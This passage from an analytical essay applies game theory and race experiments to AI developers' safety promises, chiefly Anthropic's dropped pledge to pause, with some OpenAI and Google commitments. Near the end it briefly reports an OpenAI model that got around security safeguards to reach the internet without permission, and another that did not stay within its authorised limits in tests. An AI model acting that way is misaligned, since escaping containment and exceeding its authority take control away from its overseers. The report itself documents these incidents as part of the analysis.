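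Acceleration could also be too narrow to make a developer independent. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the wider range of abilities the economy needs. A developer with superb algorithms would still need chips, data and electricity, which other people can withhold. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

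According to the Associated Press story, Amodei thinks American AI companies are now rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that broke its promises to win such a lead would soon face rivals with similar systems, and would need customers and partners again.

However, a lead of a few months is a bigger advantage when progress is faster. If ability doubles every year, a developer three months ahead is 19 per cent better than its rival. If it doubles every three months, the leader is twice as good, and if it doubles every month, eight times as good. Amodei's figure measures the gap in time, which can stay the same while the gap in ability grows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks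 about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power.

This evidence suggests that one company could gain a permanent lead, but does not show that this is likely. Still, if a developer's leaders privately think breaking a promise to hold back has even a one in ten chance of winning such a lead, reputation alone no longer gives them enough reason to keep the promise.

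Fear of contempt may restrain even a dominant company, because its people will go on living among those they made promises to. They have colleagues, neighbours and children, and most would not want to be hated. People without power can still punish them with contempt, which would keep *w* below 3 for anyone who minds it enough. This is a good reason to expect some restraint towards staff and compatriots, whom the leaders meet. It is a weaker reason to expect them to keep promises to distant people, since powerful people can choose whose opinions they hear. The East India Company's directors lived in London, where few of their neighbours had relied on the company's word in Bengal.

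## Races between AI developers

The value of keeping a promise of restraint depends partly on what rival developers do. Suppose developers A and B have each promised the public to stop training any model that reaches a certain danger level. If A stops and B continues, A loses its lead and the public faces much the same danger from B's model. A can therefore break its promise and call the breach defensive, an excuse that a company cheating its customers lacks. Outsiders can seldom check whether A really expected B to break its promise, because they usually know even less than A does about B's plans.

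Rivalry also makes punishment more dangerous. Punishment in the promise game harms only A and B, but when a developer in a race speeds up, its rivals punish it by speeding up too, which increases the danger to everyone. The gain from a breach also lasts longer, because a developer that worked faster this year starts next year ahead.

### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe work without knowing the other's choice. Safe work moved a company forward one step and Unsafe work one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both worked safely and 2 if both worked unsafely. If only one worked unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the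 fifth round on, each race had a one in five chance of ending after each round, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

A player who won or tied after working unsafely could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which the player had worked unsafely, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

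A player earns more in each round by working unsafely, whatever the rival does. Over nine rounds, two players who always work safely split the prize and earn 50 + 9 = 59 units each. Two who always work unsafely earn 50 + 18 = 68 units each if they avoid a setback, so each can expect 68 × (1 − risk) units. The expected earnings are equal when the risk is 9/68, or about 13 per cent. Above that, both players do better if both work safely.

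But each player must also consider what the other will do. An unsafe player wins outright against a safe one and has an expected payoff of 121.6 × (1 − risk), while the safe player gets 5.4. If players must choose one way of working for the whole race, safe work is the better reply to a safe rival only when the risk is above about 52 per cent, and to an unsafe rival only when it is above 92 per cent.

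The table gives the expected payoffs at four levels of risk, one of which the researchers did not test. The last two columns show how confident a player must be that the rival will work safely before choosing to do the same. As in the promise game, a straightforward maximiser compares the payoff from working safely with the payoff from working unsafely, while a constrained maximiser compares it with what each player would get if both worked unsafely.

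| Risk if always unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Confidence a straightforward maximiser needs | Confidence a constrained maximiser needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | None is enough | None is enough |
| 30% | 59 | 48 | 85 | None is enough | 79% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 68% | 41% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 3% | 3% |

Gauthier's disposition makes the most difference when the risk is between 13 and 52 per cent. In that range, a straightforward maximiser always works unsafely, while a constrained maximiser works safely with a rival it trusts enough. At 60 per cent, even a straightforward maximiser will work safely if it is fairly sure its rival will too. At 10 per cent, neither kind of maximiser has a reason to work safely, because both companies earn more if both take the risk. These percentages cover only the risk to the companies' own earnings,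 and the danger to the public could be much greater.

Players who can switch between safe and unsafe work during the race can also profit from a very small breach. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the race lasts nine rounds. A player who works unsafely only in the first round finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always works safely. That player has a 10 per cent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 units instead of 59. In a close race for a single prize, a rival that never reacts is therefore easy to exploit. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that at this level of risk the only equilibrium among four simple strategies is to start safely and then copy the rival's last choice. This result arises partly because a player who falls half a step behind in the game cannot suffer a setback, whereas a real AI disaster could easily harm the developer that held back.

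The results did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Their attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict how they played. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

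The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that, among players who had just worked safely, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. When they allowed for some pairs being more inclined to Unsafe work than others, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

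The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had worked safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was only just significant (p = 0.048) in one of the two full versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. Among players who had just worked unsafely against a safe rival, those further ahead were slightly more likely to work unsafely again. The experiment gives only modest support to the idea that fear of falling behind motivates AI developers, though that motive is plausible. The players made no promises and could not talk to each other, so the experiment did not test whether promises would have reassured them.

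### When profit-seeking rivals would slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government making them. Each firm continually chooses how fast to improve its AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed below the firms' maximum. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own AI's ability and falls with its rival's.

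Racing firms always go at full speed, and pacing firms stay level with the threshold. Let *g* be the threshold's speed as a fraction of full speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The risk of disaster rises as the firms pull further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh measure it by the constant rate that would cost a racing firm as much. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and they cannot sustain pacing if the risk is below this value. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress lowers its profit either way. If the risk is above this second value, each firm would gain by slowing down alone, so both firms racing is not an equilibrium. If the risk lies between the two values, the firms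 may settle into either racing or pacing.

In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. For every unit of current profit, each firm's future is worth 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a slight leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it prefers to race. Two profit-seeking firms could do better if both paced, but neither would slow down unless it expected the other to follow.

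Repeated dealings can provide that assurance. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the risk never exceeds the upper limit, firms that start level can keep pacing forever whenever each prefers that to both racing. They can do this with a grim trigger, in which both race forever once either departs from the agreed pace. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. In this model, firms can pace without any disposition to honour agreements.

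However, repetition does not help when the risk to the firms is low. If they also discount the future heavily enough, permanent racing is the only equilibrium outcome for firms that start level at the threshold, even if their strategies can depend on everything that has happened. The folk theorem, by contrast, allows a wide range of outcomes. Cooperation between the firms does not guarantee safety either, because for some parameter values they can earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold than by pacing.

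Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Developers use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. During the delay, a firm that cheats can build a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later. With the values above and a constant risk of 0.9, pacing is possible only if the delay is no longer than 0.61 units of time. Two racing firms' profits would grow by about 84 per cent in that time. Outside evaluators would shorten the delay if they reported each firm's internal progress to the other, and this might give even a firm with no scruples a reason to keep a promise to pace.

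The firms in the model agree on where the threshold is and how great the risk is, whereas real developers disagree about both. A developer that privately thinks the risk is below the lower limit has no reason in this model to keep a promise to pace, even if its rival has one. The firms also count only their own lost profits, although a disaster would do far more harm to other people. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about that harm would find pacing easier to sustain.

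### How long an agreement can last

The delay before a rival can respond is also central to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), in which two countries have agreed to pause developing advanced AI. In the main example, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less to copy.

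During the pause, both sides keep adding computing power, which in the example doubles every six months. So the later a follower secretly resumed work, the less time it would need to catch up, which is what Gan means by an agreement having a clock. A follower that resumed at the start of the pause would need 12 months, one that resumed after a year would need 8.6, and one that resumed after two years would need 5.7, although the visible gap between the two countries would not have changed.

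Gan adds a game with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one secretly advances and inspectors don't catch it in time, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If they catch it in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. Inspectors with less time need to search harder to reach that chance, and each country will give up at most 1.5 for inspections, since that is what it gains from the agreement.

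| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Can the agreement continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. At the original cost, it could last until month 25.5 if the follower also had to match the leader's safety research, which would make the pause safer. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

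The danger of racing can also be too great for the agreement to work. In the underlying scenario, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, and its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, higher risk always favours pacing. The results differ because a cheating country in Gan's model can win control over the other country, which is worth four times as much to it as everything else it values, so it may still think the gamble worth taking.

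Gan solves the game for one review date at a time, so a country that cheats in the model does not lose the benefit of later agreements. Gan acknowledges that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, because the countries would then have more to lose. False alarms could make cooperation harder.

Rivals of similar strength have the least time to respond. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not sustain an agreement at the original monitoring cost. American developers are probably closer to this case than to Gan's main example, since Amodei thinks they are rarely more than a few months apart. But companies under one government could probably arrange inspections more cheaply than rival countries could.

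### Pledges backed by penalties

Developers could promise restraint and accept a penalty for breaking the promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and colleagues, 2021) models a race for supremacy in which developers can work as they please or join a binding agreement to work safely. Other members or an institution sanction those who break the agreement. In the model, punishing all risky work did harm when the risk was low enough for society to benefit from faster work, while voluntary commitments with sanctions led to good outcomes in every kind of short race considered.

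The payoffs in the race experiment show roughly how large such a penalty must be. If the risk is 30 per cent, a player gains 26 units by working unsafely when the rival works safely, and 42 when the rival also works unsafely. If players lost a deposit of 43 units for working unsafely, safe work would be the better choice in both cases. If inspectors caught only half of the breaches, the deposit would have to be about 85 units, more than the 59 that each player earns when both work safely.

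Both players would gain by signing at that level of risk. If the risk were 10 per cent, neither would sign, because both would earn more by taking the risk. Developers therefore join a voluntary scheme when the danger threatens their own earnings, but none may join when it falls mainly on other people.

Researchers have also begun to test such remedies on AI agents. *CoopEval* (2026) compares four ways of supporting cooperation among agents that run on language models: repeating the game, giving the agents reputations, letting them delegate the decision to a mediator and letting them make contracts. Even if one clearly worked best, that would be weak evidence about companies. Language models have learned from many texts about games like these, and they have no shareholders, staff or rivals' secrets to consider. The rules of the game also enforce the agents' contracts, whereas two developers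 that agreed to slow down would need a court willing to enforce the agreement, and competition law might treat it as collusion.

### The case for outside enforcement

Hobbes would not have expected rival developers to keep a mutual promise to slow down, because his reply to the Foole covers only agreements that one side has already performed or that some power can enforce. Developers in a race would all have to keep the promise at the same time, and each can always find grounds to suspect the others. Hobbes's solution is a government strong enough to make breaking agreements unprofitable. This restrains cheats and also protects developers that would gladly keep an agreement but fear being the only one to do so, as a constrained maximiser might.

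Amodei reaches a similar conclusion without giving up on reputation. In his September 2026 essay, he warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and said that Anthropic had tried to start a race to the top by getting companies to compete on safety. In November, he still called this a powerful force, although he admitted that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He nevertheless asked for legislation. According to Diario TI, he argued that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public.

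This is a good argument even if most developers are honest. If each of five developers independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five would do so would be 59 per cent. Reputation and character can make each developer more reliable, but if any one of them can cause the danger alone, all of them must be reliable to prevent it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more sceptical of the race to the top. He argues that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and that even the best practices are still far from adequate. He also worries that job candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised, which would give rival companies a false idea of what attracts recruits.

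Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at the frontier. They would have to assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block training or release if the risk were unacceptable. The other proposals would change conditions that matter in the models above. Embedded evaluators would shorten the time in which a company could cheat unnoticed. Rules against training or releasing models beyond certain levels of ability without matching safety improvements would give companies a common threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh's firms have from the start. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, which would give others more time to react.

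Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but of only 14 days. A developer willing to wait longer if its rivals did the same might choose such a short period, but so might one that wanted credit for restraint without giving up much, so the choice is weak evidence about Anthropic's character. It does suggest how much a company may hold back when it cannot be sure that others will follow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so Anthropic decided to delay its next model while rivals were still releasing theirs.

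Amodei and Mowshowitz both disagree with the argument that ordinary liability law would be enough because companies would have to pay for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz says the incentives do not line up. One reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it owns. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race at low levels of risk even though a disaster would cost them all their future profits.

A more basic objection is that enforcers have interests too. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who could switch it off, and that rules for companies with large legal teams would let the leading ones shut out newcomers. Binmore would agree that officials are players in the game and do their duty only if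 something gives them a reason to. An agency that depended on the companies for expertise, or on politicians who wanted faster progress, might stop enforcing its rules. Outside enforcement therefore still relies on reputation and character, but shifts part of that burden to the agency. This can still be an improvement, since an agency does not win the race by breaking its word and can answer to courts, legislators and the press.

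Other critics think the proposed law is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would be simpler to state than a limit on the speed of development, but violations would also be hard to detect, and a company that secretly broke the ban might have no competitors.

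National laws also don't bind developers abroad. Gan's simulations suggest that some domestic rules could increase the risk of a global catastrophe if a foreign rival kept racing. The chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent when both countries race. It rises to 87 per cent if only the leader makes its researchers use older models, a rule that resembles Amodei's waiting period, because the follower catches up when both countries' systems are at their most dangerous. Rules that spread the delay more evenly and require more safety research reduce the chance to 41 per cent. These figures assume that the danger ends when either country finishes development. If it lasts until both have finished, the rule about older models lowers the chance slightly, from 99 to 97 per cent.

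Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine domestic law with export controls and efforts to coordinate with China. Hobbes thought that sovereigns, having no common power above them, relate to one another as people do without a government. A pause agreed between countries would therefore depend on what each would lose in later dealings by breaking it, and on whether each could detect a breach by the others in time to respond.

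## What AI developers have done with their promises

AI developers began publishing detailed promises about dangerous models in 2023, so there are about three years of conduct to compare with the theories. As far as outsiders know, no developer has yet gained a decisive advantage. But some promises have become burdensome to keep, and some protect people who could do little about a breach. Under those conditions, the theories begin to predict different behavior.

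### What each account leads one to expect

On the repeated-game account, developers keep promises because they will need their staff, customers, investors and governments again, and these groups can punish a breach. If this is right, developers will first weaken or break promises to people without that power, and will do the same to any promise once keeping it is worse for them than the expected penalty. It would be hard to explain on this account why a developer kept a burdensome promise when nobody could punish a breach.

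The disposition account allows for such promises within limits. The table uses Gauthier's later, narrower version of constrained maximisation and functional decision theory (FDT).

| | Repeated dealings | Constrained maximiser | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can punish a breach** | Breaks if that pays | Keeps if the other side has done its part | Keeps if the other side predicted it well |
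| **The cost of keeping rises** | Breaks once the cost exceeds the later losses | Keeps until it would have been better off with no agreement | Breaks once the cost outweighs what the trust was worth |
| **Rivals break a matching promise** | Breaks | Breaks | Usually breaks |

All three will usually break a promise that rivals have broken, so it matters who a developer made the promise to. A company that agreed with its rivals to hold back may stop doing so once they stop, but a company that promised its staff or the public to hold back whatever its rivals did is still bound.

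### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023 sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the American rules for handling dangerous germs, with stricter precautions at each higher level (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build a model before it could meet the precautions for that model's level.

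Anthropic also described how it would know when to stop. It would test for the next level's dangers every three months and whenever the effective computing power used to train a model had grown fourfold. The tests would give a warning before a model reached that level. If there was a warning and the precautions were not ready, training would stop. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which should have made the main promise easier to keep.

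Anthropic could relax its commitments in two ways. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the company's directors, and would publish any change before it took effect. The company could also loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would then consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening them. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous language models would not make its own acceptable, because that reasoning could lead to a race to the bottom.

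In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

Some Anthropic staff made stronger claims about its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka raised the matter because he thought Anthropic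 had already broken an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities.

Hubinger's remarks are in writing, but the accounts of the other conversations are a critic's recollections. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Both statements can be true, but someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic needed to know whether the lines would move. Anthropic's board could agree at any time to release the company from its commitments.

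### How the pledge changed

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund trace the changes. Anthropic widened the exception for rivals in October 2024, sixteen months before it dropped the pledge.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its precautions were not ready | An extreme emergency |
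| October 2024 | Whenever its precautions were not ready | A rival passing, or about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent precautions |
| February 2026 | When it has a clear lead, or when every competitor near the frontier has strong precautions | The absence of either condition |

If Anthropic had used the 2024 exception, it would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including from its own models, and press the American government to act. The company still introduced the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

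Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. In Kavka's terms, it was preparing for a defensive violation before any rival had committed an offensive one.

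Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may stop waiting when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

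The promise about strong competitors resembles constrained maximisation, but it requires much more confidence than the one in three needed in the promise game. If Anthropic would lose nine times as much by pausing alone as it would gain from everyone pausing, it would need to be 90 per cent confident that all its rivals would pause. With four rivals who decide independently, it would need to be about 97 per cent sure of each one. Companies seldom know that much about one another, so this promise may never take effect.

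Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has changed its default. It used to begin with strong precautions and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Under the new rule, Anthropic goes ahead when it cannot tell what its rivals are doing, whereas under the old one it would have held back.

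### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, but he joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, after the company had made its pledge. He has taken significant responsibility for the change and says he pushed for it for about a year. Models of changing leadership explain little here, because Dario Amodei was chief executive throughout.

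One of Karnofsky's reasons was that Anthropic expected a reasonable chance of building, within two years, models that would call for protection against the best-resourced states. He saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or accepting limits with a similar effect. He thought it would be a bad idea for Anthropic to do this alone. He expected some companies not far behind to treat its pause as an opportunity, so he denied that the situation was a prisoner's dilemma. If those rivals would rather race than have everyone pause, neither the folk theorem nor Gauthier's argument gives them a reason to pause.

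The pledge had also begun to affect how the company judged its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to slow down at great cost, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed it. He did not think the company's judgements had been unreasonable, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Pledges tend to create this pressure when only the company that made them can trigger them, because it can avoid slowing down by failing to notice that a threshold has been crossed.

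Another difficulty is that the evidence may never become clear. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections (ASL-3) because it could no longer show that its models posed little danger of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, Karnofsky said, it still could not show that the danger was high. He expected a pause in such circumstances to look like a false alarm.

Karnofsky accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was committing itself in a way it could not later undo, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he said he had always regarded the policy as a first version, and had never counted a voluntary pause among its main aims. He now prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable. His best example is the stricter protections, which needed work from many parts of the company. He thinks this work would not have happened without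 a policy of this kind.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the rollback by telling TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Firstpost reports that the company also said American policy now favoured competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had made little headway in Washington.

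### The critics' replies

Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic announcing the change before it had to act on it. But he says Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. He thinks a company whose promise depends on what others do should say so. The earlier versions gave the impression that Anthropic would drop its commitment only in an emergency, while under the new one Anthropic will hold back only if everyone relevant signs on.

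One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that critics of Anthropic's policy change mostly spoke of duties and broken promises, while its defenders spoke of consequences. Habryka thought both sides were right. He agreed with dropping the old policy, which he called unworkable, but said that people who break promises should be held to account. According to Mowshowitz, essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to pause when it made no sense merely because it had pledged to.

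This concession puts the critics closer to the repeated-game account than to Gauthier's, because they were asking for a penalty, not for Anthropic to do what it had promised. By trusting Anthropic less, they give it and other companies a reason to be careful about what they promise next.

People disagree about whether anyone did their part in return for Anthropic's promises. Mowshowitz says that people made major life decisions based on Anthropic's earlier assurances that it would not push the frontier, and critics have said the same about the pledge to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had planned around it. Those specifics matter a great deal on Gauthier's account, because Anthropic owes more to an engineer who turned down another job because of the pledge than to someone who only read about it.

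### What stayed, and what it cost Anthropic

Williams and Freund emphasise that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 measures whatever its competitors do, and it still has an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. But protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises that, once its models can do an entry-level researcher's work, it will produce an "affirmative case" that it has made their risks acceptable.

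Anthropic took on some new obligations. Every three to six months it will publish a report on the danger from its models, including models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. It will also publish safety goals and grade its own progress, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. Outsiders must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the new reports.

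The clearest harm to Anthropic from dropping the pledge was a loss of trust. How much trust an observer should lose depends on what kind of company would have dropped it. Suppose an observer thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic was a company that keeps promises even when doing so is against its interests. If such a company would have dropped this pledge 20 per cent of the time and an opportunist 80 per cent of the time, the observer's confidence should fall to 20 per cent. If both were equally likely to drop it, because pausing alone seemed pointless, the observer's confidence should not fall. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long expected such promises to fail, said that he had never believed in the policy and so had no reason to feel betrayed. The penalty therefore came from people who had trusted the company, most of whom had no other way to put pressure on it.

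Customers and shareholders had a stronger hold on Anthropic but less reason to use it. Customers kept getting a product with the same protections. Shareholders might well have been glad to see the pledge go, because a promise to stop developing the company's main product is a burden to them. WPXI reports that nine months after the change, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. This does not show that investors approved of the change, but it rules out a lasting refusal to fund the company.

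Staff could have punished the company more effectively. Williams and Freund, writing within weeks of the change, list lost trust among its harms but no resignations. One reason may be that unhappy employees had few better places to go. OpenAI, an obvious alternative, already had its own exception for rivals. Habryka adds that the senior employees who had vouched for the pledge were by then worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Owning shares can give staff a reason to protect a company's reputation, but it also makes leaving in protest expensive.

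If governments applied any pressure, it seems to have been in favour of the change. Enterprise AI World reported that the change came amid threats from the US Department of Defense. The timing alone does not show that the threats caused it, and Karnofsky had begun arguing for it a year earlier. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs when it confronted the department. He expects more from a company that takes a stand now than from one that promises to take a stand later.

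Several laws, including California's SB 53, draw on frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. Anthropic now deals with its legal duties in a separate document, so only the company itself and anyone whose opinion it cares about can hold it to its voluntary policy.

### Promises at OpenAI and Google

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike posted that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power.

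OpenAI made this promise to insiders, who could see whether the company was keeping it and had already given it their work. On the repeated-game account they were well placed to enforce the promise, and their departures, including Leike's move to Anthropic, did hurt the company. But the prospect of losing them was evidently not enough to change what OpenAI did. A breach was also hard to prove, because the promise set no yearly amounts and OpenAI could have claimed until mid-2027 that the rest was still to come.

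In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored sixteen companies on promises the companies had made to the American government from 2023 on. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Outsiders can hardly see how well a company guards its weights, so a self-interested company might neglect that promise first. But the researchers relied on companies' disclosures, so a company that guarded its weights well and said nothing would also have scored zero.

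Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety information with each significant new model. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a first, short safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the earlier release was experimental. In August, about sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promises. By then the safety documents were out and the model was widely used. The three-week delay was minor, but on Binmore's account such lapses become normal when nobody objects in time.

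In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, and it would have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A constrained maximiser would want such a clause as protection against being cheated, while an opportunist would want it as an excuse to break its promises. The duty to announce an adjustment is more informative, because it would let outsiders check whether the rival had behaved as OpenAI claimed.

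### Restraint in late 2026

Developers have also held back to their own disadvantage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

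OpenAI gave up revenue, and perhaps part of its lead, by waiting. But it also had commercial reasons to wait. Business customers would not want a model that exceeds its authority on their systems, and an accident would have harmed the company's reputation with everyone it deals with. So a company that cared about promises only for their consequences might have done the same.

Anthropic's six-week training delay is harder to explain by fear of an accident. When Amodei announced it on 30 November, he said that no particular incident had prompted it and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over American competitors. American companies tend to lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. The delay came more than nine months after Anthropic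 dropped its promise to pause.

Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading. A board that feared its new shareholders might have waited, but the shares rose sharply that day. Besides the index funds' purchases, one reason may be that investors expected a careful company to have fewer accidents or face gentler regulation. In that case the delay was good business, and a straightforward maximiser would have chosen it too. Anthropic's leaders did not lose money on their shares that day, though they could not have been sure of that beforehand.

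Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as a demonstration of its belief in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. An opportunist who wanted influence over the law would have reason to make a public demonstration, but so would a sincere company that wanted to persuade others to follow.

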